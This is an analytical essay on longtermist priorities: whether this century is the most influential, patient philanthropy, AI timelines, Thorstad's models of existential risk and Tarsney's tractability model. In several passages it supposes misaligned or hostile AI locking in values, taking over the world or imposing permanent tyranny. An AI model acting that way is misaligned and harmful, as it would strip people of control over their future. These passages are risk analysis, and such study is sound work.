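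The comparison with 1970 is closer, but MacAskill thinks it gives the same result. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. If influence has risen mainly because knowledge has grown, and knowledge keeps growing, later people will be more influential than we are. We still don't know, for instance, how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. But we shouldn't wait forever, because learning will slow and each generation has less of the future left to affect.

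Mogensen points out that nearly all of MacAskill's evidence compares the present with the past. Little of it bears on whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, so it does not establish a long trend of rising influence. It also implies that we are the most influential people so far, which MacAskill should doubt given the self-sampling assumption.

Mogensen's deeper objection is to the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time used to increase the number of impartial altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping a society's values as direct spending. It is hard to see why persuading people to become altruists would be investing if persuading them to abolish judicial torture is spending. We could instead define investing as using resources for a distant payoff, but then everything a longtermist does, including AI safety research, would be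 investing, and there would be no choice between the two.

Even with a clear line, a rise in influentialness would not show that we should save. Suppose a gold coin could do 1 unit of good in 1600 and can do 100 today. Suppose also that, at each date, it does the same amount of good whether its owner spends or invests it. Influentialness has risen a hundredfold, yet today's owner has no reason to prefer investing. The owner needs to compare spending with investing at the same date, but MacAskill mostly compares spending at different dates. His examples still support paying for research, because they show how often new knowledge has overturned people's priorities.

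### Patient philanthropy

A patient philanthropist invests money, perhaps for a century or more, before giving it away. The economist Philip Trammell developed the idea in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), which studies how a donor with little or no pure time preference should divide money between present and future projects. His model accounts for other donors who fund the same things and may be less patient.

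Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that in the simplest cases patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient funders spend nothing later. If a patient foundation paid for disease surveillance now, it might only replace money that an impatient government would have spent anyway. By waiting, it can pay for surveillance in the later years that the government neglects.

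How long to wait depends on the project. In answers to questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell estimated that a perfectly patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich but impatient donor should start spending after about fifty years. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general should wait until the fund is a large fraction of global wealth, which might take a thousand years. He added that such a fund would probably never grow that large, even though waiting maximises expected welfare. He also said that patience would be a mistake if ethics turned out to include a pure time preference, so the case for waiting depends on the moral-weight claim.

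Few people would save all their money to give later. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* quotes Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, who guessed that the keenest patient longtermists would give away perhaps 0.5% of their portfolio, compared with 4% for others.

Critics doubt that money saved now would be useful later. 80,000 Hours' interview with Trammell raises the possibilities that humanity will have destroyed itself, or that people will be so rich that philanthropy can do little for them. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people today, who could invest it themselves at 7% a year. If they can earn the same return as the donor, the donor gains nothing for them by waiting. This is a good objection to saving for the descendants of today's poor, but it does not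 apply to reducing existential risk, because giving people cash cannot reduce that risk.

Bouchard also cites the philosopher David Thorstad's point that most Western democracies outlaw patient philanthropy, which limits how much wealth and power foundations can build up. Some versions are legal, such as a Patient Philanthropy Fund run by the charity Founders Pledge, but a 200-year fund would have to survive many changes in the law. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* also acknowledges that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for existential risk, the area longtermists care about most.

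### Lock-in as a reason to act now

Extinction would make savings useless, and lock-in could too. Money saved to improve the world's institutions in 2226 would achieve nothing if a permanent regime took power in 2060. MacAskill notes that Trammell's model treats this danger as a discount rate, separate from influentialness. A donor could therefore think that the most influential time is yet to come and still be right to spend now.

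The table shows what happens to $1 invested at 5% for 200 years, given a constant annual chance that extinction or lock-in makes the money useless.

| Annual chance | Chance the money is still useful after 200 years | Expected value of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $17,000 |
| 0.1% | 82% | $14,000 |
| 1% | 13% | $2,300 |
| 2% | 1.8% | $300 |
| 5% | 0.004% | $0.61 |

Waiting loses money in expectation only if the annual chance is above about 4.8%. Few people think the danger will stay that high for two centuries, but some think it will be that high for the next ten or twenty years.

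Lock-in also makes early action more valuable, because whatever people achieve beforehand may last. Founders and rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. John Adams, the second president, expected America's new institutions to last for thousands of years. But founders die, and their successors reinterpret what they left behind. An AI system could keep the same goals indefinitely, and its owners could restore it from a backup if those goals drifted. If such systems arrive soon, the person in 2226 who knows far more than we do may be unable to use that knowledge. This is the best answer to MacAskill's argument from growing knowledge, but it works only if lock-in is close and people today can influence what gets locked in.

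### How MacAskill changed his mind

By 2025 MacAskill was working on how to prepare for human-level AI, which he thought might arrive within three to five years. When 80,000 Hours asked him about his earlier scepticism, he described two ways of reasoning. Someone taking the "outside view" starts from how unlikely it is that we live at a crucial time and expects broad trends to continue. Taking the "inside view" means examining the mechanisms behind those trends, as people did in early 2020 when they saw COVID-19 cases growing exponentially and realised that ordinary life was about to change.

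MacAskill said he had been informally checking which approach made better predictions, and that the inside view "just has consistently had the right answer". His examples were the pandemic, the date of the vaccine, solar power and AI progress. He added that the evidence about AI was now much better, since models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research. He also argued that "the next five or 10 years really are a special time", because investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once.

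MacAskill had objected that the argument from economic growth did not distinguish this century from the next few. The investment argument avoids this weakness by picking out a particular decade, and it relies on measured trends in spending and computing power instead of informal speculation. The track record helps with the worry about fishiness, since people who reason well about technology are less likely to be fooling themselves. But MacAskill admitted that he had not kept score formally and that superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, did not share many of his new views. Predicting the price of solar panels a few years ahead is also much easier than judging what will matter in a million years.

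MacAskill's new reasons also concern how pivotal the coming years are more than how well anyone can influence them. In the same interview he describes a century of technological progress compressed into a decade. If the twentieth century had gone that fast, three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. People would face enormous choices with hardly any time to think, so money spent in the middle of such a decade might achieve little. That favours preparing beforehand, as MacAskill now does.

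### AI timelines in 2026

Forecasts from 2026 make an early turning point look more likely but leave its date very uncertain. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) said in July that the year's evidence had made him expect human-level AI about a year sooner. He found it plausible that AI could fully automate AI research in 2028. He quoted Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with existing trends. Wiblin still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s, partly because nobody knows how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself unaided, and partly because a shortage of computing power might slow research even after AI had taken it over.

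Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues that people should spread their confidence across a wide range of AI timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. He forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and will have doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, has an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

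These forecasts make the low probability that MacAskill gave in 2019 harder to defend. Ord's interval implies about a 90% chance that transformative AI arrives within a century. Someone who accepts that, but gives at most a 1% chance that this century is the most influential ever, must be about 99% confident that the arrival of such AI, which could take over the world, would not make it so.

The forecasts do not settle whether to save. Suppose money becomes useless once transformative AI arrives. A dollar invested until 2038 grows to $1.80, but Ord's median implies an even chance that AI comes first, so its expected value is only 90 cents. A dollar invested for a century grows to about $130 and has roughly a 10% chance of still being useful, for an expected value of about $13. Ord's broad distribution therefore leaves a case for very long-term saving, unless a dollar spent now does more than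 13 times as much good as a dollar spent in a century. Ord thinks AI safety and governance are more neglected today than they will be later, which raises the value of working on them now.

### What this does to priorities

A donor who rejects the this-century claim would still rank AI, pandemics and nuclear war in the same order, but would have to weigh spending on each against saving. In 2019 MacAskill suggested that such a donor might invest, recruit and train people who share the donor's concerns, or pay for research in social science and moral and political philosophy. Later generations could use these resources for whatever turns out to matter, such as writing the constitution of a world government or setting the rules for claiming other solar systems. But he thought that even a 0.1% chance of living at the most influential time could justify spending significant resources on today's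 risks.

The claim that this century is more influential than later ones changes the ranking of risks only if the reason for believing it favours a particular risk. Someone who believes it because of rapid growth, or because we live on only one planet, has a reason to act now but not a reason to prioritise one danger over another. If the reason is that biotechnology will soon let small groups build extinction-level pathogens, pandemics should probably come first. If the reason is that AI will soon fix the course of history, the claim about this century and the belief that AI deserves the most effort depend on the same prediction. They are then not two independent arguments for working on AI, and someone who holds both for that reason should become less confident of both if AI develops more slowly than expected or its effects are easier to reverse.

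Accepting the claim because of AI also doesn't justify abandoning all work that takes years to have an effect. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book or a new research field that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

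## Does a high risk of catastrophe make preventing it more valuable?

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk of catastrophe may make preventing one less valuable. If humanity has a high chance of destroying itself this century, it may well have a high chance of doing so in the next one too, so preventing a catastrophe now would gain us only a short future. People who want more work on existential risk usually argue that the risk is high, which may weaken their case, and critics often reply that it is low, which may strengthen it. Thorstad grants the total view and the use of expected value, so someone who accepts the ethics of longtermism can't easily dismiss his argument.

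### If the risk never falls

Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)<sup>i</sup>, so the expected value of the future is:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 4v if the risk is 20% per century, and 999v if it is 0.1%.

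Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures this century's v and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The programme is therefore worth:

fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out because, when r is higher, the programme reduces the chance of extinction by more, but the future it saves is shorter in the same proportion. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is worth 0.1v, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1.8%. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v. If the programme instead removes a fixed tenth of a percentage point, it is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005v when the risk is 20%.

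If the risk is 20% per century, even a permanent programme that cuts it by 10% in every future century is worth only about 0.56v.

A constant high risk of catastrophe rules out astronomical numbers of expected future lives, but some kinds of work to reduce risk can still be worthwhile. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10 billion lives per century, a constant 20% risk per century leaves 40 billion expected lives after this century. To reach their restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> lives, the risk would have to be about 0.01%. On their inputs, AI safety work is at least as cost-effective as bednets if the future holds at least 17 billion expected lives, which is the case unless the risk exceeds about 37%. Pandemic preparedness needs 140 trillion, which is 3,500 times the number expected at a 20% risk.

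### If later centuries are better

Later centuries might have more people or better lives. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth under Thorstad's growth models, still assuming a constant risk per century.

| Value of the nth century | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| n × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| n<sup>2</sup> × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
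| n<sup>3</sup> × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes prevention more valuable, and the increase is much larger for people who think the risk is low. The last row might describe a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts that people would expand so single-mindedly, and points out that starting late would reduce the figures.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that even a short-lived civilisation could create enormous value if it filled space with happy digital minds. Suppose this century is worth v and every later century is worth a million times as much. If the risk were otherwise a constant 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, would be worth 80,000v. The same cut would be worth about 11,000v if the jump in value came after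 ten centuries, but only about 1.5v if it came after fifty. Thorstad's low figures therefore hold only if no such jump comes within the next few dozen centuries.

### If the risk soon falls

The time of perils hypothesis changes the result even without growth. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%. Survival then secures about 1,000 more centuries on average, instead of five if the risk stayed at 20%. The cut is therefore worth 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, compared with 0.1v under constant risk.

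Thorstad shows that the hypothesis has this effect only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The table gives the value of the same 10% cut for perilous periods of different lengths, each with a risk of 20% per century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
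| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and the other for a year, and both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should try to enjoy the time left.

A short perilous period has a larger effect if each century is worth more than the last. If the nth century is worth n times as much as this one, the 20v in the first column becomes 20,000v.

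### Would settling space make us safe?

Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies. Future technologies will be more powerful, so we might naturally expect the risk to rise. Anyone who expects it to fall a hundredfold or more needs to explain why.

One explanation, from Parfit, is that settling other planets will protect us. Ćirković defends this view in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). Thorstad objects, much as MacAskill does, that settlements would help against asteroids, but most pessimists worry far more about engineered pandemics and AI, which could probably reach a few colonists on Mars. Settlements light years apart might be safer, but we are unlikely to build them for many millennia, which would be too late to keep the time of perils short.

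Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that only a few settlements need to survive. Some people would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and might cut off all communication so that no hostile AI or dangerous ideology could reach them. Distance would also give settlements little reason to fight each other, as with Bolivia and Bhutan. Commenters on Rendall's post answered that a hostile AI could send a probe instead of a message, and a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Small colonies that depend on advanced technology might also be easier to destroy than Earth.

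The disagreement is mostly about whether one disaster could reach every settlement. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about 1 in 10 million. But if there were also a 1% chance of a catastrophe that reached them all, the total risk would be at least 1%, and the 10% cut would be worth at most 2v. Rendall gives good reasons to think some settlements would try to isolate themselves, but not to think they could do so soon or keep out a determined superintelligence.

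### Growing wiser or richer

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes that we will mature as a civilisation and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how this would reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's population already bears about a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe, so joining a world government would make it at most 20 times as concerned. China and India each have over 15% of the population, so they would become less than seven times as concerned. By comparison, reducing the risk from 20% to 0.1% means dividing it by 200. Better institutions could make politics more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

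I think the argument about unity leaves out the risk that countries create by competing. A world government could end an arms race even if it cared no more about extinction than today's governments do. But nobody has shown that humanity is likely to become this united within a century or two.

Pollution often rises as a country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. A 2020 model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner applies this pattern to existential risk. In the model, people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying.

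Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but has several doubts. In the model, consumption causes the risk, whereas the dangers from AI and bioweapons come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but each country would prefer others to pay.

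Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, answer the first doubt with a new model in which technology drives the risk:

consumption = A × x

risk per period = k × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

- A is the most that people could consume with current technology.
- x is the share of A that they actually consume, after giving up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection.
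- k, α and β are positive constants, with β larger than both α and 1.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology multiplies A by eight and society cuts x from 1 to a quarter, consumption doubles and the risk halves. People can therefore become richer and safer, even though each new technology is dangerous in itself. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer, the best policy reduces risk so quickly that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. This holds even if policymakers care little about the distant future.

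The model doesn't resolve Thorstad's other doubts. It assumes that giving up consumption always increases safety, and that governments coordinate well enough to do so. Growiec and Prettner add in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that if an advanced AI's values are locked in before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, perhaps nobody will act on the danger. The decline in risk could also come too late, since in Aschenbrenner's original model the risk may rise for several centuries first. After ten centuries at a 20% risk per century, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving to benefit.

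The work weakens the idea that stopping technological progress would make us safe. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress leaves people exposed to it indefinitely. They find that total risk is usually lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high.

### Could a superintelligence end the danger?

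A well-designed superintelligence might meet both of Thorstad's conditions. It could arrive this century, and if it gained a permanent advantage over every rival, it could prevent wars, stop anyone from building a deadly pathogen and block the development of hostile AI systems. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because he thinks it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. This is a large omission, because many people who expect a time of perils expect AI to end it.

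In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall adds that AI may threaten us only once. Nuclear weapons create what he calls a state risk, which lasts as long as we have them. Building superintelligence is more like a transition, and the danger may end if we survive it. If so, assuming that every later century carries this century's AI risk would greatly overstate the total risk.

A technology can pose both kinds of risk. If AI systems remain dangerous after people build them, they could still cause a catastrophe after humanity survives their arrival. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes both kinds in its model of AI development. One builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability, and the other comes with each gain in capability. Slower progress increases the first and leaves the second unchanged, while safety research reduces both.

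The 1,000 safe centuries in the calculation are worth 1,000v only if life in them is about as good as it is now. But a superintelligence that ended the time of perils would also be powerful enough to impose a permanent tyranny.

### How confident do we need to be?

None of these mechanisms is certain to work, but even a small chance of a time of perils can greatly raise the value of prevention. Rendall's example is the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. If we were sure of that rate, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If we think it equally likely that the true rate is ten times lower, as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggests, that chance rises to about 18%, almost entirely because the lower rate might be correct.

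The same averaging applies to Thorstad's model. Rendall thinks there is perhaps a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 5% chance that it then falls to 0.1% per century and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%. The 10% cut is then worth about 1.1v, eleven times as much as if we were certain the risk would stay high. If the risk has a 5% chance of falling to one in a million per century instead, the cut is worth about 1,000v. The value of the cut therefore depends far more on how low the later risk would be than on whether the chance of reaching it is 5% or 10%.

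Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar calculation. Even if there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and only a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it, the expected value of prevention falls by just a factor of 100. That reduction matters little to someone who expects 10<sup>30</sup> or more future lives.

This reply convinces me that a high risk today doesn't defeat the case for prevention. But it makes the case depend on an unlikely scenario that contains almost all the value. One commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post pointed out that the argument now relies on more than dangerous technology and a large future. It also requires people to believe that a technology such as superintelligence could remove nearly all other risks, and those who don't believe this have much less reason to be persuaded.

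### Three alleged errors

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), a working paper later published in *Ethics* (2024), applies this reasoning to well-known estimates and argues that they contain three errors.

The first is to count reductions in cumulative risk, the total over all future centuries, rather than the risk in each century. Bostrom calculated that if the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that such a cut would give humanity at least a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years. Even that chance requires the risk in each century to be below about 2 in a million, 100,000 times lower than 20%. People alive today can't achieve that on their own. If one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 later generations would have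 to run none to bring the average to one in a million.

Ord replied in comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agrees that a very long future requires very low risk, but says that Bostrom's programme only has to get humanity through the present danger, as long as there is some chance that the risk later falls for other reasons. Nautiluses have survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates are possible. Ord also praises Thorstad's point about coordination between generations, and suggests a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed budget of risk.

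The second alleged error is ignoring background risk, the danger from everything a programme does not address. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of $18 to $50 per life-year is based on the assumption that humanity will last another million years if disease doesn't kill us. Thorstad recalculates the estimate with other risks included, and then also limits the programme's effect to this century.

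| Total existential risk per century | Programme cuts biological risk in every century | Programme cuts it only in this century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 1% | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

GiveWell's best charities save a life-year for roughly $100, so the programme is more cost-effective than they are in only one of the four cases. Ord replies that a million years is a typical lifespan for a species, and that it is more contentious to assume the risk stays high permanently. If humanity had a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, its expected future would be longer than a million years. He accepts that if the risk did stay high, the benefit of prevention would fall from "overwhelming" to "large".

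The third alleged error is to assume that there will be as many people as the available land and resources can support. MacAskill imagined 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> future people, but birth rates are falling almost everywhere. The demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the global average settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, over a million times fewer than MacAskill's figure.

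Settling space would not entirely solve this. In the philosopher Christian Tarsney's model, humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light, and reducing extinction risk is more valuable than global health work if the risk is below 1.34% per century. When Thorstad assumes instead that settlers spend 1,000 years developing each new planet before moving on, the threshold drops to about 0.145%.

Ord thinks that estimating population from the available resources is crude, but better than projecting today's birth rates for millions of years. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even if the chance of a vast population is 1%, the estimate falls by only a factor of 100. Both replies are reasonable, but they still mean that most of the value comes from an unlikely outcome. Ord suggests that a better criticism might accept the expected values but question whether they should guide us when they depend so heavily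 on extreme cases.

### Which risks gain from a time of perils?

If we are in a time of perils, survival is more valuable whatever threatens it, so this alone gives no reason to put AI ahead of an engineered pandemic that would kill everyone. It supports AI work specifically if only AI could end the danger. Suppose the extinction risk is 20% this century, with a 10% chance that AI then reduces it to 0.1% per century. Otherwise it stays at 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 2v whatever the source of the risk, where v is the value of one century. Raising the chance that AI makes us safe from 10% to 11%, which pandemic work can't do, is worth about 8v.

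Someone who reasons this way should favour work that would make a superintelligence trustworthy enough to control other dangers, as well as work that stops AI from killing us. A permanent ban on superintelligence would remove one risk, but on this view it would also remove the only way out of the perilous period. Someone who expects wealth or wiser institutions to end the danger lacks this reason to favour AI work, and should support whatever most improves our chances of surviving until then.

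People who think the risk of extinction is high and will stay high should give more weight to disasters that leave survivors. Suppose a nuclear war halved the value of the next two centuries and humanity then recovered fully. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% per century, the war would destroy only about 0.1% of the future's expected value. If the risk were a constant 20% per century, the war would destroy 18%, because most of the expected value would lie in the next few centuries. In the invented comparison of AI and pandemic work, AI work leads by about 3 to 1 instead of 12 to 1 if the future holds 40 billion lives. Pandemic work comes first if the pandemic would destroy just over 5% of that shorter future.

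## Can anyone tell which actions improve the far future?

Without the tractability claim, the other claims within longtermism give a donor reason to care about the far future, but no reason to fund one project rather than another. Suppose a donor believes that future people matter, that extinction would be an immense loss and that this century is decisive, but expects any grant to do the far future as much harm as good. The expected improvement from every grant is then zero, and multiplying it by the number of future lives still gives zero, however large that number is.

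Greaves and MacAskill discuss a version of this worry that they call the washing-out hypothesis. It holds that the expected difference between two actions shrinks as we look further ahead, so fast that near-term effects decide which action is better. They accept that this is true of some decisions. If a town builds a library this year instead of next, nobody can say which choice is better for people in the year 5000.

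Research on forecasting supports the worry. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions falls towards chance within about five years but stays above it. Tarsney knows of no data on how accurate forecasts are over more than a century.

### Why extinction is the favoured case

Some effects may not fade with time. Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state as one that, once entered, can be expected to last an extremely long time. If the world could soon settle into either of two such states, and we can make the better one more likely, the benefit lasts as long as the state does. Extinction is their clearest example, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. We can know that if everyone dies in 2090 there will be no people in the year 50,000, without knowing what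 people living then would want.

Tarsney adds that an action makes a lasting difference only if the alternative would also have lasted. If a country adopts a good constitution in 2030 and keeps it for a thousand years, but would otherwise have adopted it in 2060, the reform gains only thirty years. Later governments can also repeal it. He suspects that reducing existential risk does more for the far future than reforming institutions or values, because people can more easily undo such reforms or achieve them later.

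Thorstad draws a similar boundary in *The scope of longtermism*. He accepts that a longtermist cause is a good choice for a philanthropist who is free to support any cause, but thinks longtermism holds for few other decisions.

### How long does a difference last?

Tarsney built a model to test whether the benefits of reducing existential risk last long enough. In the model, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health, which would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, or on reducing existential risk, which would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. The model counts only the benefits of reducing risk that come after those 1,000 years.

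The difference then lasts until what he calls a nullifying event. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another species on Earth or settlers from elsewhere in space might have started a new civilisation in its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years.

If humanity never leaves the solar system, the value of the grant is roughly:

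p × v ÷ r

- p is the increase in the chance that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years.
- v is the value of civilisation per year, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion years of healthy life.
- r is the expected number of nullifying events per year.

To estimate p, he supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. The $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup>. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic, and chose it to make the test hard for longtermism.

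In the other version of the model, people start settling space in 1,000 years and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time until humanity fills the galaxy, so a longer-lasting difference also affects many more people. The table shows the grant's effect in years of healthy life.

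| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 in a million | 120 | 470 billion |

With space settlement, the grant beats public health if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds this plausible but far from obvious. Without settlement, r has to be below 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years, which is very demanding because a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that.

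The result without settlement depends heavily on p being so small. If the grant reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and civilisation in the solar system became 100 times as valuable as it is today, the threshold would rise to one event every 170 years. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety imply an even larger reduction of 1 in 100 million for $1 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p.

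### Relying on tiny probabilities

Since nobody knows r, Tarsney also considers spreading our confidence over several possibilities. He suggests giving at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to space settlement and, if it happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to a rate of one nullifying event per million years or lower. The grant's expected value is then at least 47 times that of public health. When he adds minimum chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of digital minds living around each star, it rises to at least 160 billion times that of public health.

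These figures support longtermism only for people willing to act on minuscule probabilities. Nearly all of the 47-fold advantage comes from a 1 in 50 quintillion chance that the grant makes the difference and that the future is also vast and safe. Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a large, certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a 1 in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one.

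In reply to the objection that longtermism is fanatical about tiny probabilities, Greaves and MacAskill argue that the probabilities are not so small when a whole society acts. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They admit that the comparison is less convincing for one person's $10,000 donation, which would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting one.

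This reply depends on their AI estimate and works less well for other risks. On their figures, spending $250 billion on pandemic preparedness has about a 1 in 2 million chance of preventing extinction, and finding the remaining large asteroids has a 1 in 300 billion chance. A society that ignored chances below one in a million would keep the AI work and drop the other two, although the pandemic estimate is deliberately cautious. Ignoring small chances also has the problem Wilkinson identified, since at some point it means refusing a vast gain because of a tiny difference in risk.

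### Effects that nobody can weigh

The argument so far assumes that we can tell whether an action raises or lowers the odds. Greaves questions this in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you help someone across a road, you delay a few drivers, which may change when they conceive children and therefore who is born. One of those children could become a tyrant, but you have just as much reason to expect this if you walk on, so the possibilities cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

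We face complex cluelessness when we have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects from an action, but no principled way to weigh them. Bednets save children's lives and may change the size of later generations. A larger population might produce more scientists but also put more pressure on farmland. These effects don't cancel out just because we are unsure of them, and they could matter more than the lives saved.

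Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) considers what to do if the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Under one common rule, you may choose any option unless another is better on every estimate in the range. Mogensen argues that this rule may not even require a donor to prefer a malaria charity to one that grants wishes to seriously ill children, because the long-run effects of both are so unclear.

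The same problem could affect AI safety. Suppose reasonable estimates of a $100 million project range from cutting extinction risk by 3 in 100,000 to raising it by 1 in 100,000, because the research might help companies build dangerous systems sooner. If the future holds 1 trillion lives, the project's expected effect ranges from 30 million lives gained to 10 million lost. The average of the two is a gain of 10 million, but the donor needs a reason to weight them equally.

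Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also doubt that any reasonable range of estimates would include one where AI safety work does less good than bednets, but they are less sure of this than of their claim about a single best estimate.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A newer objection concerns unawareness, the problem that some of the possibilities that matter most have not occurred to us. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering what science could do for later generations. We may be making a similar mistake, and a possibility we have missed could make an apparently good project harmful.

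Greaves and MacAskill reply that failing to think of a possibility is much like lacking any other piece of information. Having it might change our decision, but a decision can still be reasonable given what we know. They also suggest adding a catch-all outcome to the calculation, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", with its own probability and value.

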